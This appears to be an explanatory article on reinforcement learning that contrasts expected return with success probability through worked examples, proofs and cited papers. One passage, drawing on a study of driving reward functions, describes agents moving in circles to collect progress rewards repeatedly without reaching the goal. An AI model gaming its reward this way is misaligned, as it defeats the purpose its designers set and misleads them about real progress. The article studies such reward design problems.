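# Why a high expected return can hide frequent failure in reinforcement learning, and how probability guarantees address it

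## What expected return measures and what a success probability measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to train robot arms and programs that play Go, chess and real-time video games.

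Many tasks also have a clear criterion for success, such as whether a parcel arrives. An agent trained on such a task can be evaluated by its expected return, which is the average total reward over all possible runs, and by its success probability, which is the chance that a single run reaches the target. Both can be calculated by hand if the task is small enough.

### A delivery robot with six locations

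Suppose a robot starts in a depot and has to bring a parcel to an office. Three routes lead there.

- The ramp across the yard takes a single move, but one time in ten the robot slides off into a ditch and stays there for good.
- The hallway takes one move to enter and then as many attempts as the robot needs to get past the people standing in it. Each attempt works with probability 0.6; otherwise the robot stays where it is.
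- The service tunnel has two stops along the way and takes exactly three moves. Nothing ever goes wrong in it.

The robot can also wait in the depot. Reaching the office earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decision-making under chance. An MDP consists of a set of states (here the depot, the hallway, two tunnel stops, the ditch and the office), the actions available in each state, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward for each such step, and a rule for where runs start. The hallway probabilities come from an example in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021). When a robot on a 3×2 grid tries to go east from one square, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

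The Markov assumption is that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a robot on its fifth attempt at the hallway has the same 0.6 chance as on its first. If the crowd in a real hallway thins out after nine o'clock, location alone doesn't determine the probabilities, and the designer has to add the time of day to the state.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. "At the depot, take the ramp" is a policy. A policy may also toss coins, or count moves, as in "wait twenty moves, then take the tunnel". Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and each run produces a trajectory: one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. The probability of a trajectory is a product, which Stanford's *0. RL Basics* writes out step by step:

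$$P_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the probability of the starting state and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. The trajectory "enter the hallway, fail once, get through" has probability 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the hallway policy.

### Expected return, and why the field uses it

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first move's reward counts in full, the second's is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the third's by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel that arrives on the third move contributes 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. Discounting means that delivering the parcel sooner increases the return. It also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. With the same $\gamma$, if no single reward exceeds 10, no return can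 exceed 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The other common way to keep the sum finite is to stop every run after a fixed number of moves.

The expected return $J$ is the average of the return over all trajectories, where each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

with $G(\tau)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau$. Nothing requires a typical run to come out near the average: a policy that returns 10 in 95% of runs and 0 in the rest has $J = 9.5$, and no run of it ever returns 9.5. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, give the maximization of expected discounted return as the standard objective of reinforcement learning.

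Why the average, and not the median or the worst case? Much of the answer is that averages of sums come apart neatly. Let $v^\pi(s)$, the value of state $s$, be the expected return of a run that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Then the value of a state depends only on the next reward and the values of the states one step on:

$$v^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

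This is the Bellman equation. For the hallway it is $v = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.9 \times v$, which gives $v = 9.375$. The depot is one move earlier, so the expected return of the hallway policy is 0.9 × 9.375, or about 8.44. Solving the equation sums over infinitely many trajectories through the hallway, one for each number of failed attempts. The same equation gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the ramp and 8.1 for the tunnel.

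Replacing the average over actions in the equation with a maximum gives the best policy. At the depot, that means comparing 9, 8.44, 8.1 and the value of waiting, which is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if the robot takes the ramp one move later. The ramp has the highest value, 9. The calculation does not depend on what the robot earned before it reached the current state. A planner maximizing the median return would have to keep track of that earlier reward, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians.

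The second reason is that anyone can estimate the average return without knowing the probabilities behind it, by running the policy $N$ times and taking the mean of the returns. On the ramp, a hundred runs typically give a mean within about 0.3 of the true 9, even if the engineer doesn't know how slippery the ramp is.

Training can use this too. Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the engineer wants to change them to raise $J$. The logarithm of the trajectory probability above is a sum of terms, and the parameters appear only in the policy's terms, so the environment's terms drop out of the derivative. Stanford's *2. Policy Gradients* sets out the resulting method, which is to sample some trajectories, multiply the derivative of the log-probability of each trajectory's actions by its return, and average the results. Updating the parameters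 with this estimate makes actions from high-return trajectories more likely. The estimate is right on average, though the notes add that it is usually noisy.

There is also a more philosophical reason to use expected return as the only objective. Many researchers assume the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal one might give an agent amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward signal.

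### Success probability

The success probability $p$ is the probability that a trajectory reaches a chosen set of states, called the target set, within the time limit if there is one. For the robot, the target set is just the office.

The success probability $p$ is also an average. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a variable that equals 1 on every path that meets the requirement and 0 on every other path, and its expected value is $p$. So $p$ also obeys a one-step recursion, but without discounting. In the hallway example, this recursion is $p = 0.6 + 0.4p$, so $p = 1$. For a robot that waits forever, the equation is $p = p$, which every probability satisfies, and the correct answer is the smallest, 0. We can also estimate $p$ by sampling runs and dividing the number of successes by the number of runs.

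The expected return $J$ depends on how much a run earns and how soon, while the success probability $p$ depends only on whether the run reaches the goal. In the robot's building, delivery is the sole source of reward, so $J$ differs from $10p$ only through discounting. Without discounting, $J$ is 10 for the hallway, 10 for the tunnel and 9 for the ramp. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the hallway still beats the ramp, 9.83 to 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ramp comes out ahead, because the hallway's delay lowers $J$ more than the ramp's one-in-ten chance of the ditch does. The two routes have equal returns at $\gamma = 0.9375$.

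Engineers who verify systems have long asked for success probability and expected reward separately. Probabilistic model checking takes a model, such as an MDP, and a precisely worded requirement, and computes the answer. PRISM, one of its main tools, has one operator for probabilities and another for expected rewards. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) applies both operators to the same target, to find the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "success" and the expected reward of getting there. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) gives real robots as an example of the technique in use, including a long-running project with mobile robots in offices and care homes.

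### Four claims that sound alike

"The robot has learned to deliver parcels" could mean at least four things. The table shows them for five policies: taking the ramp, taking the hallway, taking the tunnel, tossing a fair coin to choose between the ramp and the tunnel, and waiting twenty moves before taking the tunnel.

| Policy | $J$ (with $\gamma = 0.9$) | $p$, no time limit | $p$ within three moves | Does every possible trajectory arrive? |
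|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | no |
| Coin toss, ramp or tunnel | 8.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | no |
| Hallway | 8.44 | 1 | 0.84 | no |
| Tunnel | 8.10 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Wait twenty moves, then tunnel | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | yes |

If a policy's $J$ is near its maximum, no other policy has a much higher expected return on the chosen reward. The ramp has the highest $J$ in the table but the lowest success probability without a time limit. The robot that waits first never fails but has almost no expected return. Neither number can be worked out from the other without also knowing the rewards and the discount factor.

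**$p$ is at least 0.95.** The coin toss meets this exactly. Malaniya and colleagues write the requirement as a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ here. Their definition concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, so it does not guarantee arrival by any particular move. The requirement must also hold from every starting state, whereas $J$ averages over starting states. It cannot be met for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 in a building with a ditch like the robot's, because a robot that starts in the ditch never gets out.

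The probability of success depends on the deadline. In the hallway, the robot arrives within four moves with probability 0.936 and within five with probability 0.974, so that policy meets a 95% requirement only if the deadline is at least five moves.

Success is almost sure when its probability is exactly 1. This is stronger than the everyday meaning of "almost sure" but weaker than "always". In the hallway example, the model allows people to block the robot forever, but the probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 and so on without end, which is 0. The chance that the robot is still blocked after ten attempts is about one in ten thousand, and it remains above zero after any finite number of attempts.

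**Every possible trajectory succeeds.** *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) calls this "sure" satisfaction. The definition ignores probabilities and treats what happens after each action as if an opponent, not chance, decided it. An opponent could block the hallway forever or tip the robot off the ramp on the first try, so only the tunnel qualifies. The hallway would fail even if the chance of it being blocked were one in a million.

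Sure success implies almost-sure success, which implies $p \geq 0.95$. Neither converse holds in general. With a deadline and finitely many states, however, sure and almost-sure success are equivalent, because every possible trajectory has positive probability, so any possible failing trajectory would bring the success probability below 1.

The claims also differ in how accurate the model must be for them to hold. If the true chance of crossing the ramp is 0.85 rather than 0.9, the coin toss's success probability drops to 0.925 and the 95% claim is false. The almost-sure claim about the hallway holds whether an attempt works with probability 0.6 or 0.06, as long as the probability isn't zero. An engineer can also require guarantees of different strengths at once. Gaba's paper studies policies that keep a long-run payoff above one threshold surely and above another with probability 1, and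 finds that such a policy may need more memory than a policy that meets only one of these requirements.

A requirement such as "reach the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8" is also ambiguous about which policies must meet it. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' verification problem, every policy the robot could follow must meet the requirement, whereas the synthesis problem only requires finding one that does. The delivery robot fails verification for any required probability above zero, because waiting forever is also a policy.

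### Success probability and confidence level

So far the 0.9 and the 0.6 have come free of charge. In practice an engineer has a finite record of runs and must learn a policy from it, or judge one by it, and which runs ended up in the record is itself a matter of chance. A guarantee of this kind therefore contains two probabilities: *with 99% confidence over the training data, at least 95% of runs succeed.*

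The 95% is a success probability, meaning that in the long run at least 95% of runs of the fixed policy reach the goal. The 99% is a confidence level, which describes the procedure used to derive that claim from data. If many teams each collected fresh data and followed the same procedure, at least 99% of them would make a true claim. Any one team's claim is either true or false, and the team cannot determine which from its data.

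The ramp example shows why the second number is necessary. The ramp's success probability is 0.9. If many teams each send a robot up it twenty times, about 12% of them will see no failures, and a careless team among those might conclude that the ramp always works. More data makes that mistake less likely, but even after a million recorded runs, the robot will still land in the ditch one time in ten.

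When the 95% claim is true, at most about one run in twenty fails, and the failures are scattered. But if a team's dataset is among the unlucky 1%, the claim is wrong for every run of the policy it deploys, and the guarantee sets no lower limit on the real success probability. Taking both risks into account, the probability that a fresh dataset yields a policy whose next run succeeds is at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

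## How a policy that usually fails can have the highest expected return

With a discount factor of 0.9, the ramp had the highest expected return of any route from the depot, and nine out of ten parcels sent that way still arrived. The policy with the highest expected return can fail far more often than one time in ten.

Suppose the robot now earns a bonus for speed, with no upper limit. An engineer compares three policies. Policy A drives carefully, policy B tries a shortcut that almost never works but is extremely fast when it does, and policy C hurries. A failed run returns 0, and there is no discounting, to keep the arithmetic simple.

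| Policy | Success probability $p$ | Return of a successful run | Expected return $J$ | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| B | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 15 | 12 | 15 |

Policy B has the highest expected return, 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, but it fails in 98% of runs. Ranking the policies by $p$ reverses the order. If the engineer runs A and B once each, A earns more with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. B earns more 2% of the time, and both fail in the remaining 5%.

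*What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on route planning, describes the same problem. Its method offers a human operator several distinct routes, each with an expected return close to the best. Brindise and colleagues warn that this is "merely an expectation", because a route can meet that requirement even if the agent reaches the end in only 1% of cases, as long as the reward there is large enough.

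With some luck, training can also lead to B. In about 13% of cases, a hundred sampled runs of B contain no successes, so B's average is 0 and it looks like the worst of the three. But policy-gradient training weights the actions in each run by the run's return, so a single success of B carries as much weight as a hundred successes of A.

### How small the success probability can get

If every failure returns 0 and every success returns $R$, then $J = pR$. So B has a higher expected return than A whenever

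$$p_B R_B > p_A R_A, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_B > \frac{p_A R_A}{R_B}.$$

The product is 9.5 for A. If $R_B$ is 1,000, B has the higher expected return when it succeeds in more than 0.95% of runs. If $R_B$ is a million, one success in 100,000 runs is enough. For any positive $p_B$, however small, B has the higher expected return if $R_B$ is above $9.5/p_B$. If failures return some other fixed amount $f$, the condition is the same with $R_A - f$ and $R_B - f$ in place of $R_A$ and $R_B$.

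An engineer trying to maximize $J$ gains as much by raising B's success probability from 2% to 2.05% as by eliminating all of A's failures, since either change raises $J$ by 0.5.

These calculations are correct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats the return function as a statement of preferences, so that one distribution over trajectories is better than another if it has a higher expected return. On this reading, an engineer who assigns 1,000 to a very fast delivery prefers a 2% chance of one exactly as much as two certain deliveries at 10 each, and if the engineer doesn't believe that, the reward is wrong.

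### What a guarantee on expected return does imply

Expected return does carry some information about success, provided that the returns have known limits. Let $M$ be the most that a successful run can return and $f$ the most that a failed run can return, with $M$ larger than $f$. Successes then contribute at most $pM$ to the average, and failures at most $(1-p)f$:

$$J \le pM + (1-p)f \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p \ge \frac{J-f}{M-f}$$

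For policy A, $J = 9.5$, $M = 10$ and $f = 0$, so $p$ is at least 95%, which is policy A's actual success rate. If the engineer knows $J$ but can say only that no success returns more than 1,000, the bound drops to 9.5/1,000, or 0.95%. Policy A still succeeds in 95% of runs, but the engineer can no longer tell it apart from a policy that succeeds in 0.95% of runs and returns 1,000 each time it does. With a cap of 1,000, the expected return would have to be at least 950 to guarantee a success rate of at least 95%.

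So the bound is useful only when the cap on success returns is tight. A similar argument gives an upper limit on the probability of success. If every successful run returns at least 1,000 and every failed run at least 0, an expected return of 20 means that the policy succeeds in at most 2% of runs.

Brindise and colleagues prove a discounted version for their routes. Each route is a corridor through the map, with a goal region at its far end. An agent can also collect rewards inside the corridor without ever arriving, and these play the part of $f$. Suppose the far end is worth at most 100 and the expected return from the start is 60. If the corridor itself pays nothing, the agent arrives with probability at least 60%. If the corridor pays up to 0.5 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent could collect 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 by staying inside, and the same expected return guarantees only 10%.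 (Knowing the fewest steps to the far end tightens both figures a little.)

A recent use of the bound is in Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, who train agents to carry out tasks over a series of images. They divide each task into subgoals, of which the last is the final answer, and they pay for the share of subgoals that a checker has verified, minus a charge for errors. A complete run without errors returns 1. A run that doesn't complete the task returns at most $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share that belongs to the answer. Putting $M = 1$ and $f = 1-\alpha$ into the bound gives

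$$p \ge 1 - \frac{1-J}{\alpha}.$$

With five equally weighted subgoals, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and an average return of 0.96 guarantees that the agent completes at least 80% of runs. Guaranteeing at least 95% requires an average of 0.99. An agent could average 0.8 without completing any run, by achieving four subgoals every time but never giving a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues also found a large gap between partial credit and completion when they tested existing models on their benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested directly, scored 29.0% for partial progress but completed only 2.5% of tasks under the strict criterion.

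### Near-optimality points towards B

Theoretical papers on reinforcement learning often guarantee that a learned policy is near-optimal, meaning that its expected return is close to the highest possible. A typical guarantee, as in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022), is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's average return is within a stated margin of the optimum. Brindise and colleagues instead accept a policy if its expected return is at least a chosen fraction of the highest possible.

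In the running example, suppose the best available expected return is 20. Policy A's expected return is 47.5% of that, and policy C's is 60%. Guaranteeing at least 90% of the best expected return requires $J \ge 18$, which excludes both.

The engineer could try to improve reliability by picking a policy at random before each run. Among these mixtures with $J \ge 18$, the most reliable uses B in three quarters of runs and C in the rest, and it succeeds 21.5% of the time. If the expected return must be at least 99% of the optimum, no mixture succeeds in more than 4% of runs. In this example, a stronger guarantee on expected return forces the engineer to accept more failures.

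The probability $1-\delta$ doesn't help, because it is a confidence level. With $\delta = 0.01$, the learner has at least a 99% chance of ending up with something close to B.

Engineers often have no guarantees for policies built from neural networks. Malaniya and colleagues note that widely used training algorithms such as PPO and TD3 give no formal way to establish that the learned policy reaches its goal, so engineers can generally only test it.

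### Litvin's theorem

The policy with the highest expected return can do worse than another policy nearly every time, and by an arbitrarily large margin. Litvin (2023) proves this in *Alternatiiv keskväärtuse maksimeerimisele* ("An alternative to expected reward maximization"), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu. For any probability $q$ below 1 and any constant $c$, there is a reinforcement learning problem in which some other policy beats the one with the highest expected return by more than $c$ with probability above $q$.

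We can see why in a one-decision problem like the running example, with $q$ = 0.99 and $c$ = 1,000. Suppose one policy always returns 1,001, and another returns a million with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. The second has the higher expected return, 5,000, but the first returns 1,001 more in 99.5% of runs.

Litvin's proof is longer because the thesis also answers the natural objection that one could still maximize an average after taking the logarithm of the rewards. The logarithm compresses large rewards, so jackpots count for less. The proof therefore uses a two-part game in which maximizing the average reward and maximizing the average logarithm of the reward both lose.

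The first part resembles roulette. A player starts with one point and, before each spin, stakes any share of the current total on black, which comes up more than half the time. Staking everything on every spin maximizes the expected total. With a 55% chance of black and 49 spins, the expected total is $1.1^{49}$, or about 107 points, but the player ends with nothing unless every spin lands on black, which has a probability of about two in ten trillion. A player who instead stakes a suitable fixed fraction of the total on each spin never goes broke and, given enough spins, almost certainly finishes more than $c$ ahead.

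Maximizing the expected logarithm leads to that sensible fraction, so the second part needs a game where this method does badly. In each round, the player either takes a guaranteed reward of 3 or tosses a coin for 1 or 6. The toss averages 3.5, so over many rounds it almost certainly earns more. But the average logarithm is about 0.90 for the toss and 1.10 for the guaranteed 3, so a player who maximizes the expected logarithm always takes the 3 and gives up about half a point per round.

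Litvin makes the number of rounds in the second part roughly proportional to the square of the fixed-fraction player's roulette winnings. The cost of refusing the coin toss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it eventually exceeds any plausible difference in roulette winnings. Random variation in the coin-toss winnings grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so it stays smaller than the roulette winnings, and a player who went broke at roulette can't count on lucky tosses to catch up. The policy that stakes the fixed fraction and then always tosses the coin therefore beats both of the others with probability above $q$.

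The theorem proves that such problems exist, and doesn't show that they are common. It also depends on returns that can grow without limit. Suppose every return lies between 0 and $M$, and another policy beats the maximizer by more than $c$ with probability $q$. In the remaining cases it loses by at most $M$. Its expected return can't be higher than the maximizer's, so $qc$ is at most $(1-q)M$, and

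$$q \le \frac{M}{M+c}.$$

With a cap of 10, a policy can beat the one with the highest expected return by more than 5 in at most two thirds of comparisons. Raising the cap to 1,000 raises that limit to 99.5%.

### The smoothed median

Litvin proposes maximizing a different summary of the returns. The median is a candidate because B's median return is 0, but maximizing the plain median can give absurd results. Litvin gives the example of a bet that pays a million euros with probability 0.49 and otherwise costs one cent. The median outcome is a loss of one cent, so someone who maximizes the median would decline the bet.

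The smoothed median avoids this by adding normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to the return before taking the median. The user sets $\sigma$ to the level above which rewards start to feel large. In the bet, with $\sigma$ at one euro, the noise makes the one-cent loss almost irrelevant. The return plus noise is above zero with probability 0.74, so the smoothed median is positive and the bet is worth taking.

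Litvin proves that if one policy's return exceeds another's by a fixed margin with probability approaching 1, the first policy's smoothed median eventually becomes higher. A policy that maximizes the smoothed median therefore can't lose to another by a fixed margin with probability approaching 1. The smoothed median also exists for every distribution of returns, including those with no mean.

The smoothed median still doesn't measure reliability. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed medians in the running example are about 14.7 for C, 9.9 for A and 0.03 for B. B ranks far below the others, but C ranks first even though it fails in one run out of five. A policy that succeeded in only 51% of runs with a return of 1,000 would score about 998, higher than both A and C. Like the plain median, the smoothed median with a small $\sigma$ depends mostly on the better half of runs.

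A very large $\sigma$ brings the smoothed median close to the mean, so B ranks first again at $\sigma$ = 1,000, with a smoothed median of about 17. Litvin does not settle how to compute the best policy in practice, but suggests approximating the whole distribution of returns.

### Which tasks produce the pattern

**Speed rewards that outweigh crashes.** Driving is the best-documented case. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) reports that researchers commonly define the reward as a weighted sum, most often using speed as the term for efficiency and collisions as the term for safety. The weights then determine whether a fast policy that often crashes can have a higher expected return than a slower, safer one.

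*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions. It compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. The car that crashed earned the higher return under seven of the nine functions.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. Suppose, for illustration, that arriving returns 100, crashing returns −10 and staying parked returns 0. Driving then has the higher expected return if the car arrives on more than one in eleven trips, so even a policy that crashes on 90% of its trips has a higher expected return than staying parked.

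Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The comparison is calculated from the reward functions and doesn't measure how often the trained cars crashed. An algorithm might find a careful policy that scores even better than the crash-prone one.

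Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent moves in circles to collect the same reward for progress repeatedly and never reaches the goal. The failed runs themselves have large returns, so the policy can have a high expected return without a rare, very large reward.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reward at each step is the share of subgoals completed so far, and a task has five equal subgoals and 20 steps. An agent that completes four subgoals in the first step and then does nothing gets a return of 0.8 × 20 = 16. An agent that completes one subgoal every four steps, finishing on the last step, gets only 9. In their experiments, rewarding only changes in progress gave a strict completion rate 3.2 percentage points higher than rewarding accumulated progress at every step.

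A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the average. Litvin mentions share prices as an example. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2% of runs, and a success gives a return of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these possible returns adds the same amount to the average, so the expected return is infinite and higher than that of any policy with a finite average. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* excludes such cases by assuming that the expected size of the largest reward is finite. That assumption makes $J$ well defined but doesn't exclude B.

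A deadline can produce this pattern without unusual rewards. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) contrasts minimizing the average travel time with maximizing the probability of arriving on time. Suppose a road always takes 40 minutes, while a shortcut takes 5 minutes when a bridge is open, which is 40% of the time, and 50 minutes when it is closed. If the reward is minus the travel time, the shortcut has the higher expected return because it averages 32 minutes. But a traveller who has 45 minutes and takes the shortcut will be late in 60% of runs.

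### Which tasks exclude it

The pattern is impossible if every success has the same return, every failure has the same lower return, and there is no discounting. The expected return then increases with the success probability $p$, so the same policy maximizes both. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses such a setting, in which a model answers problems and a verifier awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

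But a model learns little from such a reward while it is still weak. The paper points out that a common training method, which compares each answer with the group's average, gets no signal from the reward when every answer in the group fails. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. Designers therefore have a reason to add partial credit, which raises $f$ and again weakens the link between $J$ and $p$.

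In many tasks, success returns vary within a limited range. Suppose failures return 0, successes return between $m$ and $M$, and some policy succeeds with probability $p_A$. The highest expected return is then at least $p_A m$, so by the earlier bound, the policy that achieves it must succeed with probability at least $p_A m/M$.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) contains a small game in which successes score from 75 to 100 and failures from −1 to 0. One policy guarantees success and averages 75. Five others average 80 without that guarantee, so maximizing the average selects one of the five. Since no success scores above 100 and no failure above 0, the selected policy must succeed at least 80% of the time. In the running example, success returns range from 10 to 1,000, so by the same reasoning the selected policy is only guaranteed to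 succeed at least 0.95% of the time.

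## Choosing what to require: a better reward, a threshold or a probability

An engineer who wants the reliability of policy A can change the reward until A has the highest expected return. Alternatively, the engineer can rank policies by a different measure, such as the probability of success.

### Five ways to rank three policies

The table applies five criteria to the running example. A failed run returns 0, and a successful run returns 10 under A, 1,000 under B and 15 under C.

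| Criterion | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 9.5 | 20 | 12 | B |
| Success probability | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.80 | A |
| Median return | 10 | 0 | 15 | C |
| Probability of a return of at least 12 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | C |
| Mean return of the worst 10% of runs | 5 | 0 | 0 | A |

Expected return doesn't reflect how unevenly returns are spread across runs, so one success by B makes up for 49 failures. Ranking by success probability counts only arrivals, so a policy that arrived in 96% of runs with a return of 0.01 each time would rank above A.

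The median is one example of a quantile. The 10% quantile is the return that separates the worst 10% of runs from the rest, and in finance it is called value at risk. In the running example, the best policy depends on which quantile the engineer chooses. At levels up to 5%, all three policies have a quantile of 0. A has the highest quantile above 5% and up to 20%, C above 20% and up to 98%, and B above 98%. A quantile ignores how bad the runs below it are.

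Farhi proposes maximizing the threshold probability, which is the chance that a run returns at least some amount $\rho$. If $\rho$ is above 0 and at most 10, this probability equals the success probability in this example, and A ranks first. C ranks first for thresholds above 10 and up to 15, and B for thresholds above 15 and up to 1,000. A run that returns 11.9 counts as a failure at a threshold of 12, just like a run that ends in the ditch. Apart from borderline cases, a threshold requirement is equivalent to a quantile requirement. For example, if at least 90% of runs return 10 or more, the 10% quantile is at least 10.

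Farhi suggests plotting the highest achievable probability against the threshold and using the slope of the curve to measure the trade-off between reliability and a higher threshold. With only these three policies available, raising the threshold from 10 to 15 lowers the achievable probability from 0.95 to 0.80, and raising it to 1,000 lowers the probability to 0.02.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return of the worst runs, here the worst 10%. For A, half of those runs fail and the other half return 10, so the mean is 5. B and C both fail in more than 10% of runs, so both score 0, even though C succeeds 80% of the time and B only 2%. Averaging over a larger share of runs separates them, but it can also change which policy scores highest. A and C tie at 50%, C leads above that, and B overtakes C at about 99.2%. At 100%, CVaR is the expected return.

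CVaR is also still sensitive to large rewards. Suppose a policy fails in 9% of runs and returns 1,000 in the others. Its worst 10% of runs average 100, twenty times A's score, even though it fails almost twice as often.

### A reward of 1 for reaching the target

The simplest way to fix the reward is to give the agent 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Expected return then equals the probability of success, as *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states formally, so any method that maximizes expected return favours A.

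The agent must earn the 1 at most once per run. Suppose runs last 100 steps and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the target. A policy that arrives with 90 steps left in 20% of runs has an expected return of 18, while one that arrives with 10 steps left in 95% of runs has an expected return of only 9.5. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses a 0/1 reward to judge which goals an exploring agent can reach, and avoids this problem by ending the run on arrival.

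They also discount, as most training algorithms do. The expected return is then

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until arrival, and runs that never arrive contribute 0. (The reward here belongs to the state the agent has reached, so there is one more factor of $\gamma$ than in the earlier delivery example. The extra factor is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the ranking.)

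Discounting can put the less reliable policy first again. Compare a policy that reaches the target in 5 steps with probability 0.7 and one that takes 50 steps but succeeds with probability 0.99:

| Policy | Steps | $p$ | $V$ with $\gamma=0.99$ | $V$ with $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0.70 | 0.666 | 0.697 |
| Slow | 50 | 0.99 | 0.599 | 0.942 |

The slow policy scores higher only if $\gamma^{45}$ is greater than 0.7/0.99, which means a discount factor above about 0.9923.

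Discounting has this effect on a reward meant to measure success because it acts like a risk that the run ends early. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) introduces a clock that stops at a random time, so that maximizing the discounted score means maximizing the chance of arriving before the clock stops. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the clock has a 1% chance of stopping at each step and runs for 100 steps on average. If the robot's battery failed with probability 0.01 at each step, 0.666 and 0.599 would be the true success probabilities, and the fast policy would be more reliable. If the battery is fine, the discount factor imposes a deadline that the real task doesn't have.

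A discounted score still gives some guarantee. Runs that arrive after step $n$ contribute at most $\gamma^{n+1}$ each, so Yang and colleagues can show that

$$P(T\le n)\;\ge\; V-\gamma^{\,n+1}.$$

For the slow policy with $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound guarantees nothing about arrival within 50 steps, and guarantees a probability of at least 0.466 of arrival within 200. The bound never rises above 0.599, however large $n$ is, although the policy succeeds 99% of the time. To guarantee 95% this way, $V$ would have to be above 0.95, which even a policy that never fails achieves only if it arrives within about five steps.

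### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that the highest achievable discounted score approaches the highest achievable success probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues study how close to 1 $\gamma$ needs to be. They train language models to solve maths problems, where success is a correct answer and each word fragment (token) of reasoning is a step. A little discounting is useful there because it favours shorter reasoning, which takes less compute.

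Write $\varepsilon$ for $1-\gamma$, $L$ for the average length of a successful run and $H$ for the maximum number of steps. Ayoub and colleagues show that

$$J_\gamma = p\,\big(1-\varepsilon(L-1)\big)+R,\qquad |R|\le \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $p$ dominates, and length matters only between policies with the same $p$. They prove that for any finite set of policies there is a discount factor below 1 above which the highest-scoring policies are the most reliable ones and, among those, the quickest. For runs of up to 100 steps, the error term $R$ could be as large as 0.49 with $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the formula of little use, but it is at most 0.005 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

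The required discount factor depends on how close the competing policies are. Suppose the most reliable policy succeeds in 99% of runs after 100 steps, and a rival succeeds in 98% after a single step. The reliable policy then ranks first only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9999. An engineer usually doesn't know these figures before training. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) states more generally that a discounted sum can't express the aim of reaching a target with the highest probability without restrictive assumptions about the MDP. The proof by Ayoub and colleagues relies on such assumptions, namely a finite set of policies and a fixed limit on the number of steps.

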